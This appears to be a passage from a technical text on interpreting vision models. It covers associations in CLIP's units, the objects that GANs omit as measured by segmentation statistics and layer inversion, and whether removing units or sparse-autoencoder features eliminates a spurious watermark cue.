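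Studying single units also shows how an association varies with activation strength. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures that activate one of CLIP's Africa units to different degrees. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but the medium ones, which are much more common, seemed to reflect mainly people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would have described the unit as a detector of national symbols.

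None of this shows that CLIP treats people unfairly in a given task. Goh and colleagues point out that a unit for a sensitive subject could even help. For example, a unit for hate speech could let the model match a hateful picture with a caption that rebuts it. OpenAI did show, in a harmless case, that associations can change the model's decisions. One unit responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$", and by activating it, the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Repeating this with the terrorism unit would be a useful test because it could link the unit to a specific error.

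CLIP also suggests that a model can represent a concept without having a single unit for it. The OpenAI researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they found no unit for the city. They suspect that CLIP encodes this information as a direction in its activations or as some more complicated pattern.

The number of training pictures does not fully determine which units form. Every version of CLIP that Goh and colleagues examined had a unit for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom. In those versions, a unit for Europe seemed to represent the United Kingdom.

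### Objects that generators leave out

Comparing a generator's images with its training photographs makes some gaps easier to find. If the photographs contain people and the images don't, the generator has failed to learn something in the data. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for such omissions by using a segmentation network to compare how much area each of 336 kinds of object covered in 10,000 training photographs and 10,000 generated images.

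Let $t_c$ be the share of pixels that object $c$ covers in the training photographs and $g_c$ its share in the generated images. An object is rare in the data if $t_c$ is small, and the generator underproduces it if $g_c/t_c$ is far below 1. Suppose fountains cover 0.1% of both sets, while people cover 1% of the photographs and 0.2% of the generated images. The generator reproduces the full share of fountains, though they are rare, but only a fifth of the share of people. This comparison can't show what the photographs themselves lack, because that requires knowing each object's share in the world.

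Progressive GAN's church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. Its bedroom generator underproduced people, cushions, carpets and lamps, among other things. Bau and colleagues compared whole generators using the Fréchet segmentation distance, which combines the differences between generated and real images in objects' average areas and in how those areas vary together. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an older design called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs had a distance of 5.57, so StyleGAN's images still differed measurably from its training data, though much less than those of the other two generators. StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

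These statistics could be misleading if the generator draws people so badly that the segmentation network doesn't recognise them. Bau and colleagues therefore took single photographs that contain a neglected object and searched for the closest picture the generator could make. Finding a random vector that reproduces a given photograph is very hard in a network with 15 layers, so they searched for activations at an intermediate layer instead. With $f$ for the later layers and $\ell$ for the difference between two images, the search looks for

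$$r^* = \arg\min_r\, \ell\big(f(r),\,x\big).$$

A generator's later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if no activations $r$ make the later layers produce a person, no random vector can make the generator produce one. But the search may find activations that the early layers would never produce, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the whole generator can produce the image.

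The generator left large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence out of its reconstructions, rather than smearing or distorting them, and drew the scene as if they had never been there. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, the 2025 survey, still describes the finding this way. When given a picture from outside its training category, the bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

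A failed reconstruction shows that the generator omits something only if the search would have found a better image had one existed. In support of this, Bau and colleagues showed that the search could almost perfectly reconstruct images the generator had made itself. But an exact solution exists for those images, and the researchers trained the network that provides the search's starting point on images of the same kind. The search also favours activations close to that starting point. A photograph of a person might be harder to reconstruct even if suitable activations exist. The reconstructions are therefore stronger evidence that the generator tends to leave people out than that it could never generate them.

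Rarity doesn't explain all the omissions. Bau and colleagues point out that people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator omits people and not fountains. They suggest that GANs omit objects that are too difficult, and people vary greatly in pose and clothing. But Progressive GAN's architecture can represent people, since its conference-room generator has units for heads and bodies. People are probably larger and more central in photographs of conference rooms than of churches, which would make them more useful to learn. Training a church generator on photographs with larger figures would test this.

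### Whether removing a unit removes the bias

Zeroing the unit that best detects a spurious cue may remove only part of the cue's effect, because other units may carry the same cue. Suppose a watermark adds 5 points to a network's score for "carton", 2 through its best watermark unit and 3 through others. Zeroing the best unit would remove only 40% of the effect. Bykov and colleagues found similar units in ResNet-18, which makes this a realistic concern.

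Their pairs of pictures with and without watermarks could also be used to test a repair. For each plain picture $x$ and its watermarked copy $x_w$, one can measure

$$D = P(\text{carton}\mid x_w) - P(\text{carton}\mid x)$$

before and after removing the unit. If the average of $D$ falls to zero, the repair has worked for this class. If it hardly changes, the cue still reaches the class score in other ways. In CoinRun, for example, the network could still detect some saws after Hilton and colleagues had disabled its saw feature.

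Removing a unit can also harm predictions that rely on it legitimately. Without its water unit, a classifier might stop mistaking other birds on ponds for drakes but also become worse at recognising lakesides. If the unit is in the last hidden layer, a more careful repair is to set only its weight to "drake" to zero. Any other units that respond to water, ripples or reeds would remain. Singla and Feizi suggest changing the training instead, by using more varied pictures or marking which regions belong to the object.

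Features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might be better targets for removal than single units. If several units carry a watermark signal, an SAE could represent it as one direction, and removing that direction would affect all of those units at once. But the SAE could also split the signal into separate features for large characters, small characters and logos, and then removing one would leave the others. SAE features can also vary between training runs, so a watermark feature that appears in one run might not appear in the next.

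Recent experiments on removing objects and artistic styles give only indirect guidance on removing spurious cues, because targets such as dogs and cakes are not spurious. Stable Diffusion could still draw dogs without its dog neurons, and suppressing *DUNE*'s subunits often did less unintended damage to captions than suppressing whole units or SAE features. A direct comparison would apply each method separately to the same classifier, removing the watermark signal until $D$ reached zero, then measure how much accuracy the classifier lost on pictures without watermarks.
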